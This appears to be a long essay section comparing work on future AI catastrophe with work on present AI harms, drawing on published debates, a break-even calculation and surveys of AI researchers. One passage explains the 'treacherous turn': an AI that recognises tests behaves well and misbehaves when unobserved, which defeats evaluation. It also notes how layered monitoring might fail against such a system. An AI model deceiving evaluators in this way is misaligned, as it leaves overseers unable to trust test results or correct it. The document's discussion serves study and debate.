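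In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define a speculative risk more exactly, as one where the true risk may be zero and research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The true chance was either zero or one, and more measurements settled it. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and further observation won't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

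The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes this distinction on the grounds that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Learning facts that are now unknown, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could settle much of that uncertainty too.

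The reply also argues that it would be a mistake to set speculative risks aside even if the distinction held. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" thought very bad scenarios unlikely because the world doesn't usually change that fast. The base-raters were wrong, even though history supported their reasoning. This example benefits from hindsight, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as one that came to nothing. Still, COVID shows that an unproven danger can turn out to be real.

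The asteroid is also a poor argument for ignoring speculative risks, because astronomers responded to it by taking more measurements. Research is very valuable if it can settle whether a risk is zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend funding it. Their definition supports investigating the danger before restricting people's freedom because of it.

The other half of the contrast also needs qualifying. Some present harms are hard to establish. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research on the damage done by social media feeds remains contested after years of public use. And future harms needn't fall on hypothetical people. Häggström, who used to argue from the interests of future generations, now prefers to point out that AI might, within years, kill people who are alive today. The argument's remaining point is about accountability. Known victims can already demand a remedy, and anyone who chooses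 to neglect them has to justify that choice.

### Extinction talk as a distraction

According to the distraction argument, attention to speculative future risk takes money, talent or political will away from addressing present harms. Häggström quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". A harsher version of the argument is that AI companies benefit from this attention, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and legislators who are worrying about superintelligence aren't asking where the training data came from.

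*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have decided how much risk from AI is tolerable because legislatures and the public haven't. It says technologists invoke an arms race and "existential" risks so they can discard safety thresholds that date from the early nuclear age. If that is right, talk of extreme danger has made safety standards looser.

By September 2026, worry about self-improving AI had spread to voters in suburban New Jersey, who raised it with their congresswoman at a meeting. Barrett (2026), who attended, thinks the public should treat technology executives' apocalyptic talk as a "misdirection play" (*Making Sense of AI Dread?*). His best point is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe an existential threat as if they were bystanders and somebody else ought to prevent it.

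Häggström replies that the distraction charge depends on whether the future risk is real. If it isn't, resources should go elsewhere, but if it is, discouraging people from talking about it would be dangerous. He argues that it is real from much the same premises as MIRI, put more cautiously: machines far better than people at seizing control are possible, they may arrive soon, and their goals could conflict with human welfare unless developers take great care. He adds that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence and gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He grants that the premise about goals isn't proven, but complains that critics rarely say which premise they reject.

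This is a good reply to people who treat suspicion of the companies as evidence about the risk, but it doesn't answer everything. Bristow and colleagues note that corporations can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for profit whether or not the stories are true. A company could accurately describe a real danger to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. People who suspect this should look hard at the proposed rules, but they'd have no reason to cancel the research. Even a real risk doesn't justify unlimited attention, since researchers could be wasting their time if they can't reduce it.

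The charge also depends on the assumption that one field gains attention only by taking it from the other. Häggström contrasts two possibilities. The total attention given to AI's effects on society may be fixed, or it may grow when any part of the subject becomes famous, so that concern about extinction also increases concern about bias. Which is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and the two early studies he cites, one of them an experiment, do not support the view that attention is fixed.

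He had also expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet. He found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, ranks the replacement of humans by AI as a more serious threat than bias, but in the same breath says that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". (Häggström says openly that his own heart is mostly on the safety side.)

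The events of 2023 fit the theory about company interests only in part. The pause letter would have cost the companies money. The short statement on AI risk that Hinton and over 500 others signed two months later fits better, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on racing. Häggström admits that this lends some support to the critic Émile Torres, who sees safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want unhindered AI development, as members of one family. He would still rather see ethics and safety researchers ally against the accelerationists. His reason comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". A company that can't control its AIs can't reliably stop its chatbot from producing racist slurs or promise anything about a superintelligence.

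### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet. They had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a few months after the original essay, that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They argue that a laboratory result affects society in stages. Somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so even very fast progress in methods would change the economy over decades.

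Much of their evidence comes from settings where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Newer products can appear to spread faster than they do. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

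Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI spreads like this, governments should concentrate on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the fraud wherever the email came from.

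The two strategies can conflict. Releasing models openly gives defenders better tools and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Restricting AI to a few companies would make containment easier at the expense of both benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't think policymakers can simply compromise between the two, though they list many measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Their view of AI as "normal" technology also leaves room for regulation. According to a legal review in Jotwell, their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

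The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. When it wrote, there was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study had found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. For an intelligence explosion, the adopters that matter are the AI companies. They face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their newest models immediately. This is a serious problem for the normal technology view, because automated AI research doesn't have to spread beyond these companies. Slow institutions then become a reason for concern. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

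In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He argues that self-improvement wouldn't automatically bring superintelligence. If a company announced that AI had built its next model, that might mean only that a model had proposed thousands of small changes and kept those that worked, or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Even in the second case, a cure for a disease would need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

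He also presented data showing that, over roughly two years, the accuracy of models from three frontier companies rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters to anyone who wants to use these models. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, so a business could give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, and then a business couldn't use it unsupervised for anything important.

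Requirements such as clinical trials limit AI's benefits, but cyberattacks don't have to go through them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their prediction about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society has prepared. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that governments have done too little about it.

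They still prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies, partly because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time. How much that time matters depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion. If progress stays at its present speed, a few months hardly justify a licensing regime, but in an intelligence explosion those months might bring as much progress as years do now, and a government might badly want the delay.

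By November 2026 the position had moved further towards measurement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its agenda. They say they take the possibility of such self-improvement seriously, although expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. They recommend alignment as only one part of the defence and say that resilience "must become central".

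A year earlier, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* had already found much to agree on in a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the normal technology view would have failed if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

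Their main remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* group expects automated research inside companies to be enough, and at the time gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. This disagreement is narrower than whether to prepare at all. Writers with no stake in either camp have reached similar conclusions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research. It treats as less certain how much that would speed up AI and how severe the risks would be, but still recommends some preparation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* notes that waiting for definitive evidence may also carry risks.

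### Feedback from real systems

Engineers usually make a technology safe by running it, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and people who work on present systems can do this. If a hiring program scores women lower than equally qualified men, a team can measure the gap, change the program and measure again. A team designing safeguards for a superintelligence can't find out whether they work until one exists, and by then a failure may be irreversible.

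Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. There is no such record or precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude. They also expect ordinary use to expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous. A robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

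But an AI that understands its situation might behave well until it no longer has to. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn", and Häggström thinks it is becoming a difficult obstacle to evaluating the safety of advanced models. To see why, suppose that a system misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a fault is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is excellent evidence that it doesn't have this problem. But a system that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it, and can recognise a test, would pass all 1,000, so a clean record can't distinguish it from an honest system.

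Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defences outside the model. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to espionage, where an intelligence agency with superb computer security still has to worry about whether its employees are spies. It argues that layers of ordinary security would fail against a much more capable adversary.

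In the joint essay, both sides expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. That concession makes it hard to rely on trial and error in deployment to catch the problem, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice to avoid giving AI systems enough power for undetected misalignment to be catastrophic.

The argument from feedback also favours near-term work less than it seems to, because much research intended for stronger systems is done on existing ones. The joint essay endorses work on monitoring models' written reasoning, interpreting their internals and supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors. Each of these methods can fail visibly on current models. Only the final step, from existing models to superhuman ones, cannot be checked. Meanwhile, some harms of deployed systems give very poor feedback, as the unsettled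 research on social media shows. The argument is a good reason to prefer checkable projects in both kinds of work, and it counts most against detailed plans for machines that nobody knows how to build.

### Alignment as the way benefits arrive

Another reason to work on present systems, besides preventing harm, is to make them more useful. After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text is likely to continue, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Training on human feedback makes it much better at doing what users ask. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about alignment as a defence against misuse, but they call it "instrumental" in bringing language models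 to market. On this reading, aligning AI and making it beneficial are largely the same activity.

That is true of chatbots, but alignment doesn't bring most of the benefits by itself. Hospitals have to fit a model into their record systems, and regulators have to decide what it may do. Sometimes a new law is necessary too. The American ESIGN Act of 2000, for example, helped people trust online transactions by making electronic signatures legally valid. Governments can also lose the benefits by hurrying, as New York City did with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

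People worried about an intelligence explosion also object that this work speeds up capabilities. Useful products earn money that pays for larger models, and better assistants help their makers do AI research. If faster progress is dangerous, the work does harm that satisfied users won't notice. How much it speeds up progress depends on how soon the companies would have found the same methods without help from alignment researchers. They had strong commercial reasons to look, so the acceleration may be modest.

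But those commercial reasons also weaken the case for adding researchers to this work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive much of the progress in controlling AI, because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. An extra researcher paid by a charity or a government adds less where companies already fund the work. Companies have much less reason to protect people who aren't their customers, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring program. So a funder could accept that alignment produces AI's benefits, leave most of that work to the companies, and fund work on harms to third parties.

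The methods may also not work on far stronger systems. Human feedback works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can do that for a letter of complaint, but few can do it for a million lines of code or the design of a new AI system. If the raters can't, training rewards whatever looks right to them. A defender of present work can reply that developers learn where feedback fails by using it, and that this helps them design something better. That seems right, although nobody can yet say how much of what they learn will apply to a superhuman system.

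### A break-even calculation

Suppose a funder can assign 100 researchers either to explosion preparation or to reducing the harms of systems now in use. Preparation averts more harm if

p × d × L > h

where p is the chance of an intelligence explosion, L is the loss to expect if one happens, d is the share of that loss that the 100 researchers could avert, and h is the harm that the same 100 would avert by working on present systems. Both sets of figures below are invented. They count harm in lives, with lesser harms converted into the same unit, which is itself a contestable step.

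| | Invented set A | Invented set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion (p) | 20% | 5% |
| Loss if it happens (L) | 800 million lives | 80 million lives |
| Share averted by 100 researchers (d) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Harm averted by preparing (p × d × L) | 1,600 lives | 4 lives |
| Harm averted by present work (h) | 200 lives | 400 lives |
| Better use of the researchers | Preparation | Present systems |
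| Value of d at which the two are equal | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The losses correspond to a one-in-ten chance in set A, and a one-in-a-hundred chance in set B, that an explosion would kill everyone alive. Neither set of figures is absurd, and changing d alone reverses both answers. If d is 1 in a million in set A, preparing saves 160 lives, fewer than present work does. If d is 1 in 1,000 in set B, preparing saves 4,000, far more than present work does.

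Since the terms multiply, the result for set A would also reverse if p or L were more than eight times too high. But there are better ways to limit those errors. Auditors can measure at least some of h. L can't exceed about 8 billion if only people now alive count, though counting future generations removes that ceiling. Estimates of p vary widely, but p can't exceed 100%, and forecasters at least publish their estimates and argue about them.

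Almost nothing constrains the value of d. If 10,000 researchers together could halve the loss and all contributed equally, 100 of them would avert 1 part in 200 of it, far more than either set requires. If MIRI is right that current methods will almost certainly fail, 100 people improving those methods might avert nothing. They might also avert very little if later AI systems could redo their work in an afternoon. And d could be negative if their research sped up capabilities or their advice led governments to adopt harmful policies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject cost-benefit calculations like this as a basis for AI policy, say that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size.

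A very uncertain d isn't necessarily small. If d has a 1% chance of being 1 in 200 and is otherwise zero, its average is 1 in 20,000, which is enough to favor preparation in set A but not in set B. An equal chance that preparation does the same amount of harm would bring that average to zero.

The formula also leaves out any help that present work gives with the future problem. If the 100 researchers would avert a share c of the future loss while working on present systems, the condition becomes

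p × (d − c) × L > h

If everything learned from present systems carried over, so that c equalled d, present work would be the better choice however likely or terrible an explosion was. In set A, preparation is better as long as c is less than seven-eighths of d.

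## Surveys of AI researchers at large

Two teams have asked thousands of AI researchers questions such as how likely an intelligence explosion is and whether work on the future problem is worth more today than other work. The answers can't show a funder how much harm 100 researchers would avert.

Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the more detailed survey in October 2023 and published it two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). They tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random subset of the sample.

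O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider population for *What are AI researchers worried about?* between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team, at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints, including people who apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society. It offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

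### The explosion argument at even odds

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose "even chance", meaning 41% to 60%, as in the team's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

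That isn't the same as giving even odds to an intelligence explosion, because the argument is conditional, and someone who thinks AI will never do nearly all research can still accept it. Two related questions came closer to asking for a forecast of what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. For AI that is vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The typical respondent therefore expected enormous change within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, but thought a sudden jump unlikely.

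The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents expected the full automation of their own occupation, AI researcher, to take longer. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that could do every task better than people could also do AI research.

The oddity matters because, on the newer account, AI only has to automate AI research to start an explosion. But Grace and colleagues asked only about an explosion that comes after machines have surpassed people at everything, and such machines are closer to the one Good imagined in the 1960s. A respondent who expected automated AI research in 2030 and competent robots in 2080 had no clear way to say which of the two would set off the explosion. The even odds are therefore good evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the idea of a feedback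 loop, but they tell us little about the scenario that Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for.

### Support for safety research of both kinds

Of the 1,329 people who answered a question about AI safety research, 70% said that society should prioritise it more than it does. The figure was 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The result does not specifically measure support for preparing for an intelligence explosion, because the question defined safety research as any AI research that aims mainly to minimise risks rather than improve capabilities. The examples included research on long-term existential risks and policy research on how to "maximize the public benefits of AI".

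Grace and colleagues tested whether the examples affected the answers. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw an additional example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models so that their decisions are fair. The two halves' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. With a sample of this size, the test would probably have detected a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations.

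The result suggests that researchers' support doesn't change noticeably when "safety" explicitly includes fairness, but it doesn't show whether they value both kinds of work equally. To find out, a survey team would have to describe each kind separately and ask respondents to choose between them, or at least ask some about bias alone and others about existential risk alone. Advocates of either kind can cite the 70% as support, but not as evidence that researchers prefer that kind of work to the other.

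Grace and colleagues also asked a set of questions that bears more directly on the choice, about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the alignment problem. Russell worries that a very capable system would follow a request literally and miss what the person meant. Of the respondents, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems.

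Someone can consistently hold all three views. A researcher might think the problem is important but expect early work to be useless because the relevant systems don't exist yet. Or they might think the problem is so hard that an extra person would achieve nothing. In terms of the break-even calculation, such a researcher accepts a large loss (L) but doubts that researchers can avert much of it (d). Nobody asked respondents for their reasons, so this is only one possible reading. Respondents were also comparing the problem with "other problems in AI", which for most of them probably means getting models to work better, not auditing hiring software.

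Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, and many respondents were worried about near-term harms. Most (86%) said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, followed by dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). But every scenario, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals, drew one of those two answers from more than 30% of respondents. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by "extreme" concern alone, that catastrophe came directly below bias in hiring and similar decisions.

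Respondents were less sympathetic to other people's fears. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them to what extent concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of those asked, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". The question didn't specify whose concerns, so some respondents may have been thinking of newspaper readers and others of safety specialists.

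### Researchers' greatest worries

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 written answers. Software sorted the answers badly, so the team read them and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. No category got more than 11%.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
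| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% for existential risk became the headline, but it depends on how the team defined its categories. One answer in the "disempowerment" category expressed fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, an outcome Grace and colleagues would count alongside extinction. The four categories closest to preparing for an intelligence explosion (alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and disempowerment) add up to 10.4%. The true combined share may be a little lower, because some answers fall into two of them, and not everyone who mentioned alignment was thinking of superintelligence. One person in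 the alignment category worried about "increasingly high-stakes decisions" by systems whose alignment nobody has checked, a concern that could apply to AI used in hospitals today.

Combining categories also helps the other side. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Many of these respondents seem to regard the technology as neutral and its users as the problem. Responsible AI researchers take a somewhat different position, since they usually want developers to change the system. Only 4.5% of respondents named bias, the founding concern of that field, as their greatest worry, hardly more than chose alignment and control. Women mentioned bias twice as often as men, 8% against 4%.

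Views about artificial general intelligence (AGI) divided respondents more sharply. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The list of worries fits that description, but 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so it's hard to know what respondents were agreeing to. Even so, a person can worry mainly about fraud this year and also expect machines to match people eventually.

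### Researchers and the British public

For comparison, O'Donovan and colleagues used surveys of the UK public from 2023, including one by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups differed most about benefits:

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI can't have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

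The 87% figure makes the researchers look more enthusiastic than they were, because it combines the 54% who saw more benefits than risks with the 33% who saw about as many of each (Tech Brew, 2025).

The two groups largely agreed on harms. Asked to pick from a list of ways AI could make people's lives worse, both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while researchers' was people spending less time with each other. Researchers were stricter than the public about training data. Just under half said companies should need explicit permission from the creator to train on a work, compared with 37% of the public, though a quarter of the public answered "don't know".

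The team compared a worldwide sample of researchers with people in one country, which is a limitation, though its UK respondents didn't differ much from the others on major issues. A larger limitation for judging priorities is that the public chose harms from a list, while the 3% came from an open question put only to researchers. The comparison therefore supports the team's claim that researchers and the public share many everyday concerns, but it can't show that they rank extinction similarly.

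### Why 3% and 38% to 51% are compatible

Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the other survey, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same people could easily have given both results, because one team asked how likely such an outcome was and the other asked what worried respondents most.

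Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions, and 45 of them put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Asked for their single greatest worry, one of the 45 writes "malicious use" because they think extinction might happen late this century, while criminals are using AI now. Another puts extinction at 15% but writes "jobs" because they think mass unemployment is far more likely. If 42 of the 45 reason in a similar way, and the other 55, who think extinction less likely, all name something else, only three write "existential risk". The same researchers can therefore produce 45% on one question and 3% on the other without contradicting themselves.

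The difference in question format pushes the figures further apart. Respondents asked to give a percentage for "human extinction" have to consider the possibility, even if they had never thought of it before, while an open question mostly brings out what they already had in mind. The surveys also differ in sample and year.

The 3% is still some evidence about priorities. A person who ranked worries by expected deaths would put a 10% chance of extinction above almost anything else on the list. Most AI researchers evidently don't rank their worries that way. They may give more weight to problems that are certain or close, or that they feel able to influence. Or they may not really believe the 10%, which was a round number they entered partway through a 16-minute survey.

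The same reasoning applies to near-term concerns. The table shows that 4.5% name bias as their greatest worry, but the other 95.5% may still care about it.

### Wording and the size of the risk

Grace and colleagues varied their questions to see how much the answers depended on phrasing. They asked all respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. They also asked nearly all of them one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

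| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

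The median in the third row is twice the median in the second, when it should be lower. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction (terrorists using AI to design a virus would be another), so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all causes involving AI. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The pattern suggests that many respondents were expressing a level of worry rather than a worked-out estimate.

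Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. Some respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain dates, and their answers implied 34 years. A separate group was asked about machines that could take over all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, and its date for a 50% chance was 2116 instead of 2047. The two questions seem to describe the same event, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

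A more extreme case comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which members of the public estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% median would be meaningless. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, argues that this is unlikely, because a person who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something tiny. That is a reasonable defence of "not negligible", but it doesn't show that 5% is a better estimate than 2% or 15%.

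Asking for a yes or no instead of a probability also changes the impression the results give. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of 327 language technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Someone who disagrees that this is "plausible" may still give it a 3% chance. A journalist could fairly report that most of these researchers reject the idea, but in Grace and colleagues' format the same person would count as taking the risk seriously enough to give it a number.

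### Accusations of bias

Critics of the AI Impacts survey object to its questions, its funding and its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that treating researchers as forecasters hides how uncertain and divided they are.

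The complaint about the assumption is correct for the question on long-run effects. An answer of 5% there means 5% if such machines exist, so leaving out the "if" overstates the risk. But the other extinction questions included no such assumption, and they drew answers that were as high or higher. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents had in mind, and that few may have meant literal extinction. It also notes that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction was mentioned, even as an example.

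Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts survey. *Scientific American* connects AI Impacts' backers with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that she has written a detailed case against expecting AI to wipe people out. AI Impacts adds that work like this is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. These replies can't rule out an unconscious influence on which questions the team thought worth asking. The UCL survey is open to a similar charge, since its co-author Jack Stilgoe is a critic of the attention that AI safety gets. That team chose an open question about a single worry, reported the 3% in its abstract and concluded that policymakers should stop "speculating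 on future potential risks". Both teams published the wording of their questions, so readers can judge the results without trusting either team.

Low response rates are a bigger problem for both surveys than funding. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from 9%, if all nonrespondents thought the chance was lower, to 94%, if they all agreed. The possible range for the UCL survey is wider. A large sample doesn't solve this problem, so any use of these figures depends on evidence that nonrespondents resemble respondents.

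AI Impacts has collected a fair amount of evidence about who chose to answer its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so the questions about extinction couldn't have attracted most participants, though some could have guessed the topic from the links to earlier surveys and the organisers' names. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few quit because of the questions. The team also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

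Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the survey. She was partly right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But this hardly affected the result, because 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Researchers with more than 20 years in their field were less worried, with 48% giving it at least that chance.

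The best check for whether an excess of safety enthusiasts raised the survey's estimates is to look at respondents who had thought less about the subject. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as overall. Among those who had thought about it a lot, it was 9%.

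Grace and colleagues' paper also reports a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little about it. This is almost certainly a mistake, because elsewhere the paper gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The figures for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes appear to have been swapped. Switching them back gives 41% against 34%, which fits the overall result of 38%. People who had thought more about the subject were therefore only modestly more concerned.

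None of these checks can detect people who did not take part because of their opinions but were otherwise similar to respondents. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had not taken part. Of the 12 who did, two wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this motive was.

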